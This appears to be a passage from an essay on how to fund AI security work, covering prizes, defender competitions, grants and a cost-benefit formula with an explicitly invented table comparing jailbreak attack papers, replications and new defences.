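Prizes can reward work that conferences don't. According to *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), Hugging Face offered $4,000 in computing credits for the best reproductions, including $500 for the best falsification or negative result. It also set aside credits for 750 participants, who claimed them all within three days of the start. Participants produced 6,816 reports, about three for every paper examined. The turnout suggests that many people will check published work for a small reward and free computing time, at least when the event is new.

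Competitions and bounties in AI security more often pay people to break systems than to defend them. Defenders benefit when a company fixes the flaws that are found, as with Anthropic's bounty programme for Fable 5, but the person who designs the fix gets no prize. A competition for defenders could invite teams to submit guardrails and pay other teams to attack them. The score would have to combine how long a guardrail lasted with how many harmless requests it let through, since a guardrail that blocked everything would otherwise win. The organisers would also need new attackers for the final round, so that teams couldn't tailor their guardrails to the first group's habits.

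Grants are better suited to slow work. A 19-day event is too short for a replication that needs several people to label thousands of responses, or for a defence that requires retraining a large model. Grants can also pay for maintenance that rarely leads to a publication, such as keeping a registry of attacks accurate or updating test software when models change.

### How could a funder compare projects?

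A funder with a limited budget might have to choose between one more attack paper, a replication and a defence. A simple way to compare them is:

Value per unit of cost = chance of a useful finding × net harm averted × chance that nobody else would do it ÷ cost

Net harm averted means the harm the finding would prevent, minus any help it would give attackers. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

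| Project | Chance of a useful finding | Net harm averted | Chance nobody else would do it | Cost | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another role-play attack | 80% | 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Attack on a neglected target | 30% | 10 | 60% | 2 | 0.90 |
| Replication of a widely believed claim | 30% | 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.75 |
| New type of defence | 5% | 100 | 50% | 5 | 0.50 |

The role-play attack is the most likely to succeed, but it is the least valuable because it prevents little harm and someone else would probably publish it anyway. The order of the other three could easily change. If the defence had a 10% chance of working instead of 5%, its value would double to 1.00 and it would rank first. Few funders could tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance in advance, so they have good reason to support several kinds of project.

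Past results give a rough idea of how likely a project is to succeed. Reproducing an attack under its original settings usually confirms what the paper reported, whereas replicating it with new models or stricter judges has overturned more beliefs. A funder looking for surprises should therefore prefer replication. The record for defences is discouraging, since Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 that they tested. But a funder who would accept a defence that slows attackers down could assume a higher chance of success.

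The harm averted is much harder to estimate because data on the damage jailbreaks cause are so scarce. A practical substitute is to ask developers beforehand what they would do differently after each possible result. If a company would keep the same guardrail whether or not a replication succeeded, the replication may still be good science, but it won't make that company's users safer. Even a dull replication could be very valuable, though, if it would lead the company to drop an expensive guardrail that doesn't work.

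Other researchers are more likely to do the work anyway if the area is crowded. Iyer and colleagues counted 357 new attacks in the first 100 days of 2026, so a funder can assume that someone will soon try most of the obvious variations. If another team would publish the same attack six months later, the grant only speeds up publication by six months. Defences are harder to assess because companies may already have built something similar in secret, and a funder might need to ask them in confidence.

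Agents make it harder to judge whether a replication would happen without a grant. Volunteers now rerun papers in exchange for computing credits, so a grant for a simple rerun may pay for work that would have been done anyway. Replications that need human judgement are less likely to happen without funding. Funders could check these assumptions by counting how many of the projects they turned down were completed within a year or two, by the applicants or anyone else.
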